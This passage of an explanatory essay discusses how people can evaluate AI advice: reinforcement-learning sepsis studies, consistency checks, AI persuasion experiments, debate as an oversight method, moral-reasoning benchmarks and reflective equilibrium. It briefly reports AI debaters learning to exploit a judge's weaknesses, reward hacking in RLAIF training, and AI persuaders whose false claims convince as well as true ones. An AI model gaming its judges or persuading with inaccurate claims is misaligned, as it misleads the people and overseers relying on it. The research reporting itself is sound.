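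That isn't a very demanding standard. The program had no information about where the infection was or how soon doctors had dealt with its source, for example by draining an abscess, and either could affect both treatment and survival. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or counted later outcomes somewhat less. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that another method's recommendations for treating sepsis also changed significantly with the input variables, the length of the time steps, the reward and even the random numbers used in training.

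Earlier trials offer mixed evidence that vasopressin helps. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, in which 778 patients received norepinephrine either alone or with vasopressin. Overall, vasopressin didn't demonstrably improve survival. Among patients with less severe shock, 35.8% of those given vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone. This fits the idea of starting early, but the difference in vasopressin's effect between milder and more severe shock could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for doctors who read AI studies, notes that trials of vasopressin and similar drugs together suggest a 5% lower risk of death, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. It says the benefit in OVISS is larger than expected and advises caution.

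The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah similarly said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study is a good reason to test earlier vasopressin, but its records aren't enough to determine whether doctors should adopt the rule.

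### Simulators, small changes and trials

A simulator lets researchers try a strategy without risk to patients and find out exactly how well it does there. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a sepsis simulator to test a method of off-policy evaluation for cases where part of the patient's condition is hidden. Each decision in the simulator is whether to use antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator, which gives eight combinations. The researchers generated 10,000 patient histories under one strategy, used them to estimate the value of another, and did this 50 times. The true values were −1.799 for the strategy that produced the histories and −2.275 for the new one, so any method that ranked the new one higher would be wrong.

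Simulators are therefore good for finding faulty estimation methods. They are less help in deciding how to treat real patients, because a simulator built from hospital records has the same gaps as the records. When Komorowski and colleagues used the AI Clinician's model of patients to simulate the doctors' treatments, the model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and the true figure was 22.5%. But they had built the model by counting what happened under those treatments, so the close match doesn't show that it can predict what would happen under the treatments the AI Clinician recommends.

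Another approach is to depart from human practice gradually. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. Suppose a hospital considers changing only one of the five decisions in the earlier example and leaving the other four to doctors. One record in ten matches this new strategy, so 100,000 records contain about 10,000 useful ones. If the change seems to help, doctors can try it, and their new records will help the hospital evaluate the next change.

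This could take years, and it could miss a strategy whose parts only work together. The players in Brinkmann's game had to accept three losses before reaching the best rewards, and someone who evaluated one move at a time would have stopped at the first loss. Similarly, a treatment plan might need both less fluid and earlier vasopressin, even though either change alone would do harm.

A randomized trial can test a large departure directly. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, the groups should be similar even in ways that nobody recorded. But a trial can require many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 36%, it needs about 2,300 patients in each group, three times as many as VASST had in total, so VASST could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

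*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a larger trial, VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending that doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and recommending that they wait until it reaches 0.4. All adults with septic shock at these hospitals take part, and the main outcome is survival at 28 days. Doctors can depart from the recommendation when they think it best, so some patients won't be treated according to it. The trial therefore measures the effect of a hospital recommending a threshold.

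VASSPR tests whether starting vasopressin earlier is better, as the OVISS rule generally recommends, but it doesn't test the rule itself, which also considers lactate, organ function and the time since shock began. If the lower threshold saved lives, doctors would still not know whether they needed a program or could get the same benefit from the threshold alone. A trial could answer this by comparing the program with the better threshold. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. If they choose at random which hospitals start first, the introduction can also serve as a trial. Letting the keenest hospitals start first could make the comparison misleading, because those hospitals may differ from the others in many ways that affect survival.

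A trial of a program also has to include the people who use it, because doctors don't always follow its advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical-care physicians AI advice about sepsis cases, and compared how often they chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. Experts had rated every combination of doses, and the highest-rated one counted as the best treatment. This method is a quick way to study the effect of advice without treating patients. But it can't show that a program is better than the experts, because any disagreement with them counts as a mistake.

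Even a good trial tests a strategy only on the patients, hospitals and period it included. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned strategy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of care change. An average over thousands of patients can also hide a rare, serious weakness like the one KataGo had with rings of stones.

### Looking for contradictions

Some decisions can't be checked by their results, because there is no outcome to measure or it arrives too late. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose a way to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask a system several related questions and check whether its answers obey a rule that people understand.

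They tried this on three tasks and found failures in all of them.

| Task | Rule | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating chess positions | Equivalent positions should get the same evaluation | A chess program gave opposite evaluations to two equivalent boards |
| Forecasting sports records | A record can stay the same or improve, but can't get worse | GPT-4's forecasts for different years made a record improve and then get worse |
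| Deciding on bail | A longer criminal record shouldn't make the decision more lenient | An AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record |

The chess rule holds because, when neither side can castle, every move in a position has a mirror image in the position reflected from left to right, so the same side must be winning in both. A tester who can barely play chess can notice when a program evaluates the two differently. These failures come from systems of 2023 or earlier, and current ones might well pass the same tests, but testers can apply the same rules to any system.

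Probability provides many such rules. Suppose Ron, the political consultant, asks a program for the chance that his candidate will win a two-candidate election, and it answers 60%. In a separate conversation, he asks about the opponent, and it answers 55%. One of the two must win, so the chances should add up to 100%, not 115%. Ron doesn't have to wait for the election to know that the program has made a mistake. The two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one of the answers is wrong by 7.5 points or more.

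Anyone willing to bet at the program's odds could also lose money because of the contradiction. Ron could sell that person a $60 ticket that pays $100 if his candidate wins and a $55 ticket that pays $100 if the opponent wins. He would collect $115 and pay out $100 whichever candidate won.

Daphne can make a similar check. If a program gives an operation an 80% chance of success, and says that a patient has a 90% chance of surviving the year after a successful one, then the chance of both should be

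0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If it answers 60% when she asks about both together, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. She can't tell which from the arithmetic, but she has good reason not to base a decision on any of them until she knows more.

A contradiction is strong evidence of an error because true answers can't contradict each other, but the evidence is only as strong as the rule the answers break. The rules of probability have no exceptions, but the rule about bail is a legal judgement and could have exceptions, such as a defendant with a past felony who has always turned up in court. With language models, testers should also repeat each question, in case the contradiction is only chance variation.

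### Why passing proves much less

If the program changed its answers to 60% and 40%, it would pass Ron's check, but it would also pass with 90% and 10%, or with 5% and 95%. At most one of these forecasts can be right. A program with no information about politics could pass every time by answering 50% to every question about a two-candidate election.

More checks can rule out more errors, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. KataGo could have rated a position and its mirror image at the same 99% and then lost its ring of stones in both. Developers can guarantee that a program passes the mirror test by having it evaluate both boards and report the average, but if it overrates both, the average is also too high. Passing is therefore weaker evidence when developers have trained or adjusted a system to pass the same checks.

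A check is most informative when a system could easily fail it and nobody prepared the system for it. Gottesman and colleagues ran such a check on a sepsis program, though they don't call it a consistency check. They taught the program to choose treatments after sorting patients' measurements into 100 groups. They then repeated the process four times with the same data and method, changing only the random starting point for the sorting. On average, the new versions agreed with the first one on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first version fell to 14%.

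Two different recommendations don't contradict each other the way 60% and 55% do, because two neighbouring doses may be equally good. But if starting the computer from another random number would have changed the advice for three out of four patients at Daphne's hospital, the advice depends too much on something unrelated to the patients. The hospital could discover this in an afternoon, before considering a trial. Even if all the versions agreed, they might share a mistake, such as the conclusion that severe cases do better without treatment.

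Willa can use this kind of check too. She could describe her children's quarrel to a language model several times, then again with only their names swapped. If the model consistently favours whichever child has a particular name, its advice depends on something irrelevant. It passes if it favours the same child under either name. But a model that always favoured the child who threatened to break off contact would also pass, so Willa would need some other reason to reject its advice.

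## Checking a strategy against human practical wisdom

If a language model advises Willa to give more money to the child who threatens to break off contact, her best reason for rejecting the advice may be that it seems wrong to her. Aristotle would want her to take that reaction seriously because she has decades of experience with her children. But the model could still be right. Johnson and colleagues list this problem among their open questions, asking how people would know if AI wisdom exceeded human wisdom.

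A sceptic can argue that they wouldn't:

1. Hard decisions often have no agreed measure of success.
2. Without one, people have to judge a machine's advice by the reasoning behind it.
3. Judging that reasoning takes at least as much wisdom as producing it.
4. So people couldn't tell that a machine was wiser than they were.

Hard decisions often lack an agreed measure of success, but many have a partial one. If Willa's children still aren't speaking in five years, the whole family will agree that something went wrong. A system that advised thousands of families could build a record on measures like this. A good record would be evidence that the system predicts how families behave, but not that it gives peace the right weight against fairness.

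People can also check more than a system's reasoning. They can look for contradictions in its answers, or ask people years later whether they are still glad they took its advice (though the choice itself may have changed what they want). But Johnson and colleagues largely agree with the sceptic. They see wisdom in how someone selects a strategy, so they think a test of wisdom has to examine the reasoning as well as the result, because an unwise decision, such as betting the family savings on a horse, can still turn out well.

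### Recognizing advice one couldn't have given

The claim that judging a strategy takes as much wisdom as producing one is the weakest part of the argument. Few people can quickly factor 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Fan Hui didn't think of the reply AlphaGo predicted during their game, but he preferred it to his own move once he saw it.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a capacity, usually translated as "understanding", for judging well what someone else says about the matters that practical wisdom deals with. He distinguishes it from practical wisdom, which determines what a person should do. He also quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked people who work everything out for themselves highest but still called those who listen to good advice good.

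Suppose Willa's children are quarrelling about money, and a friend tells her the real cause is that her daughter gave up a job to nurse their father and nobody has thanked her. Willa might never have thought of this, but she can check it against what she already knows. The quarrel began in the week of the funeral, and her daughter keeps mentioning the hospital.

Willa is in a worse position if the advice is about how to weigh what she already knows. A system's advice might rest on the same facts she accepts but imply that she cares slightly too much about keeping the peace. To check this, she would have to rely on the same sense of proportion that the advice calls into question. The sceptic is therefore wrong about overlooked facts and considerations but has a good case about weighing. If the system had often pointed out things Willa had missed, she would have some reason to trust its weighing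 too, but only a weak one, because someone can be good at noticing what matters and still bad at judging how much it matters.

### When bad advice is convincing

Bad advice can also feel like something a person recognizes as true. In one part of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then discussed each claim with an AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. When the adviser argued against their first answer, 74.7% of people who had started out wrong ended with the right answer, and 50.7% of people who had started out right ended with the wrong one.

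If half of such contradictions were correct, the chance that an adviser who had just changed someone's mind was right would be

0.747 / (0.747 + 0.507) ≈ 0.60.

This estimate is rough, because people who start out wrong may change their minds more or less easily than people who start out right. But it suggests that people who hear one side are only a little better than chance at recognizing a good correction.

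In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and human experts. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, a person or an AI system tried to change a participant's mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which British policy positions to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants' agreement 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

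Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and keep its messages about as short as the debaters'. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

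The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

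The experiments measured how much people changed their opinions, not whether their new opinions were better, so they don't show that AI advice is bad. They do show that feeling convinced, or feeling that one has learned a lot, is poor evidence that the advice is good. Willa could ask a model for its three most important claims and check each one, which would at least keep her from being persuaded by the sheer number of claims.

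Waiting before acting would help Willa less than it seems, because over ten months much of the effect of a good argument might wear off along with that of a misleading one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Letting two systems argue

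One response is to have a second AI system argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, known as debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could recognize the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

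In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the debaters could help simply by quoting the passage, and later studies found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information. A wiser adviser may likewise have the same facts as everyone else but understand them better.

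Two studies have since used human judges and questions with known answers to compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 sessions of each kind with 68 people, half of whom held sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and chose people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

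| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in both studies, but some of the improvement in the newer one may come from people dropping a mistake without recognizing the truth. People who began with a false belief, lost confidence in it and then guessed would improve from 41% correct to about 50%. The study's percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people at first and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had simply guessed between two answers, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time.

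The group votes suggest that an easy way to improve accuracy is to have several people judge the debate separately and then combine their answers. Discussing the debate with other people did not help, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In groups of copies of one AI model, discussion could make the answers worse. When one judge disagreed with two others, it gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, judges in that position corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

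Results are mixed when weaker models act as judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges the solution. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

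These judges were programs, and five combinations are too few to establish a rule. But the idea makes sense for people too. When a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run it, but Willa has no similar test if a critic tells her that her plan is unfair to her son. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit without further exchanges, so she could show a second model the first one's advice and ask what is wrong with it.

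Developers can also use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a method of reinforcement learning with AI feedback (RLAIF) in which one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, the first replies, and a model judge decides. As the title indicates, models trained this way were less likely to earn reward in unintended ways. But Carro and colleagues also mention a study in which debaters trained on mathematical problems learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also share a blind spot that neither can point out to the judge.

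### Courts, dilemmas and whose standard counts

The debate studies could mark answers right or wrong, but in law and ethics, researchers have to choose a standard first, and their results depend on that choice.

In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant didn't, while the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

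GPT-4o did better than the judges if judges should follow precedent and ignore their sympathies, but worse if experienced judges are the standard. The judges may have sensed that a strict reading would be unjust in this case, which Aristotle would have counted as wisdom, or they may equally have been biased in favour of someone they liked. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured which factors affected the decisions, not whether those factors should have.

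*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 40 models with 16 US Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases. The researchers asked each model to pretend to be a justice and choose a side. Some models scored near the centre of the scale, and a few small ones scored as more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the court's liberal justices. The scale is based on the justices, who disagree with one another, so a model's position shows which justices it votes with, not how well it judges. A model could score near the centre because it weighs each case carefully or because its errors cancel out.

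*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. A committee of experienced members and judges marked the answers. It found serious errors of legal logic and said of one answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also marked the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the committee's. These experts could recognize bad reasoning that looked plausible, but the study doesn't show whether they would recognize reasoning better than their own, since the models did worse than competent candidates.

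Researchers can compare a model's moral decisions with those of ordinary people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also favored inaction more strongly than people did when breaking a moral rule would produce a better result. Further experiments suggested that these tendencies come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

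These differences don't show who was right. Greater altruism might be an improvement on ordinary behaviour, and philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the researchers also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might advise someone not to report a colleague and, when the question is reworded, not to keep quiet either. This is a mistake on any moral view, because the person has to do one or the other.

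Apart from the Supreme Court comparison, these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. Even if models improve, people still need to decide what counts as better.

### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers can also score a model's reasoning about a dilemma rather than its decision. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting from tests of wise reasoning in people. In these tests, a participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what to do next, and raters score the answer against criteria set in advance. For AI systems, Johnson and colleagues would write new, more detailed dilemmas, including some that an AI might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

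*MoReBench* (2025) applies this approach to moral reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetizing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and commits no fault, and 0 if it meets none and commits every fault. For example, if the positive criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 and the only fault is worth −3, a response that misses only the criterion worth 2 gets 4 points for the criteria it meets and 3 for avoiding the fault. That is 7 of the 9 available points, or about 78%.

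One strength of the method is that a model can score well without agreeing with the experts' decision. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). The model still has to mention the points the experts listed. A second expert checked each list, but 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and people elsewhere might have included other duties to family or community.

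The models' scores on MoReBench were disappointing. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the experts had to list everything relevant while the models had to write an answer. When they asked three leading models to write lists of criteria too, the models' lists covered 84–89% of the experts' criteria, compared with 68–72% for the same models' ordinary answers. The experts also missed more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models missed of theirs. In addition, 44% of the experts' lists broke MoReBench's own rule about how general the criteria should be, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

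These results make a low score on MoReBench much weaker evidence of poor moral reasoning, but they are less convincing as evidence of good reasoning. Four small models' lists of considerations covered 81–86% of the experts' criteria, almost as much as the leading models' lists. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones, or such lists are fairly easy to write. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that listing considerations isn't the same as organizing them into a sound answer.

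MoReBench also shows how a standard set by people could fail to detect wisdom greater than theirs. If a model raised an important point that every expert had missed, the benchmark would give no credit for it. Someone would have to read the point and decide whether it mattered, which again relies on people's ability to recognize good advice. This is harder with a long list, since a reader faced with 50 extra points may miss the one that matters.

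Raters also see only what a model writes, and a model can satisfy a criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" by adding a sentence to every answer. To test whether the model's expressed uncertainty affects its advice, testers could remove an important fact from the case and see whether the answer becomes less confident or includes a request for the missing fact. They would still need to know which facts are important.

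### Adjusting principles and judgements together

Each of these tests takes somebody's judgement as fixed and measures the machine against it. Reflective equilibrium is a way to compare judgements without treating any of them as beyond correction. The philosopher John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It works roughly as follows:

1. Begin with judgements about particular cases that you hold firmly after calm thought, preferably cases in which you have nothing to gain.
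2. Look for general principles that would explain them.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever you have less reason to keep.
4. Test the result on new cases, and continue until the principles and judgements fit together.

For example, Willa believes that parents should treat their children equally, but also that she was right to pay for her son's operation without giving her daughter the same amount in cash. She can keep both judgements if she revises the principle to say that parents should give equal weight to each child's needs. The new principle may then change her mind about the present quarrel, if her daughter needs money because she gave up a job to nurse her father.

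A machine can take part by proposing principles or finding cases that someone's principles don't fit. The person only has to decide whether one of their own judgements still seems right when compared with the others, not whether the machine is wiser overall. Johnson and colleagues hope that people and AI systems will continue to adjust their values together in this way. They think permanently aligning AI with today's values could hold back moral progress.

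The method has well-known weaknesses. Someone with consistent prejudices can reach an equilibrium that contains them all, because consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Two careful people may also reach different equilibria. If a persuasive AI system chooses the test cases, it can influence which judgements seem odd. People should therefore choose some of the cases themselves and ask a second system for cases that count against the first one's advice.

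### Should the town leave the riverside?

Suppose a town has a district of 400 homes by a river, behind an old levee (an embankment that holds back floods). A planning system advises the town to buy the homes and abandon the district now. The town's officials would rather raise the levee and stay.

Abandoning the district would cost $120 million. Raising the levee would cost $30 million, but each flood that still came over it would do $200 million of damage. If the chance of such a flood is *p* each year, staying for 30 years costs on average

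30 + 30 × 200*p* = 30 + 6,000*p* million dollars.

The officials estimate *p* at 1%, based on a century of town records. Staying would then cost $90 million, which is less than the other plan. The system's estimate is 3%, because heavy rain has become more frequent and new roads upstream drain into the river faster. At 3%, staying would cost $210 million. The two plans cost the same if *p* is 1.5%.

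This part of the disagreement is about facts. Engineers can measure how fast the river now rises after rain, and compare how well each method would have predicted recent floods in similar towns. If they find that the chance is close to 3%, the officials should revise their estimate, however long they have lived beside the river, because the river has changed and their past experience of it is no longer a good guide.

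Suppose the engineers find that the officials were right about the 1%. The system still recommends leaving. It estimates that each flood would kill ten people, which makes an average of three deaths in 30 years. Leaving costs only $30 million more than staying, or $10 million for each death prevented. The officials accept all these figures, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about values. They object that 400 households would lose their neighbours and that many older residents would never feel at home anywhere else.

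| Point in dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| How often floods will come over the raised levee | Measurements of the river, and forecasts tested on other towns |
| Whether to wait ten years for better forecasts | Partly facts: how fast forecasts are improving, and the chance of a flood meanwhile (26% if *p* is 3%) |
| Whether neighbours would stay in touch after moving | What happened to districts that have already moved |
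| Whether adults may choose to live with the danger | No measurement, but the town can compare it with other risks it allows |
| How much a community's survival counts against three lives | No measurement, and perhaps no agreement |

The officials can still test their values by looking for an equilibrium between their principles and their judgments about particular cases. They start from the principle that nobody should have to leave their home for safety. But two years ago they evacuated a block of flats with cracked foundations, although many tenants wanted to stay, and they still think they were right. To justify the exception, they could say that the flats were in immediate danger, or that a collapse would have killed people next door. The second reason leads them to a narrower principle, that adults may accept a danger to themselves but may not impose it on others. That principle counts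 against their own plan, because floods also endanger children and rescue crews.

The system's advice needs the same test. If it follows from a rule that nobody should live with a certain level of risk, the rule may also require the town to empty a hillside district where wildfires are just as deadly. If the system doesn't recommend that, the officials can ask what the difference is. They should also ask the system separately whether the town should leave the district and whether it should stay, in case it tends to answer "no" to both.

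The officials and the system might end up with a plan that neither proposed. The town could ban new building in the district, offer to buy any home at a fair price, start with families who have young children, and let older residents stay as long as they wish. The officials and the system might still disagree about how much the town should spend on rescuing those who stay.

The officials should give up their judgement if it depends on a false factual belief, or if they can't reconcile it with other judgements they are less willing to abandon. They should also distrust it if it was influenced by something they wouldn't accept as a reason for it. For example, they may have approved the district's newest houses and be embarrassed to demolish them. People often can't see such influences in themselves, so someone without a stake in the decision should look for them.

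Losing an argument with the system in a single meeting isn't enough to settle the question, because the system could probably out-argue them even if it were wrong. After the meeting, they should ask other people to check its main claims and ask a second system for the best case for staying. If they still can't find a fault but remain convinced that leaving would be wrong, they may have noticed something they can't yet put into words. That would justify searching longer, but the longer they search without finding anything, the less weight the conviction deserves against three expected deaths.

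Even if the officials come to agree with the system, the residents should hear both cases before the town decides. They know what they would lose by moving, and some may raise a consideration that neither the officials nor the system thought of.
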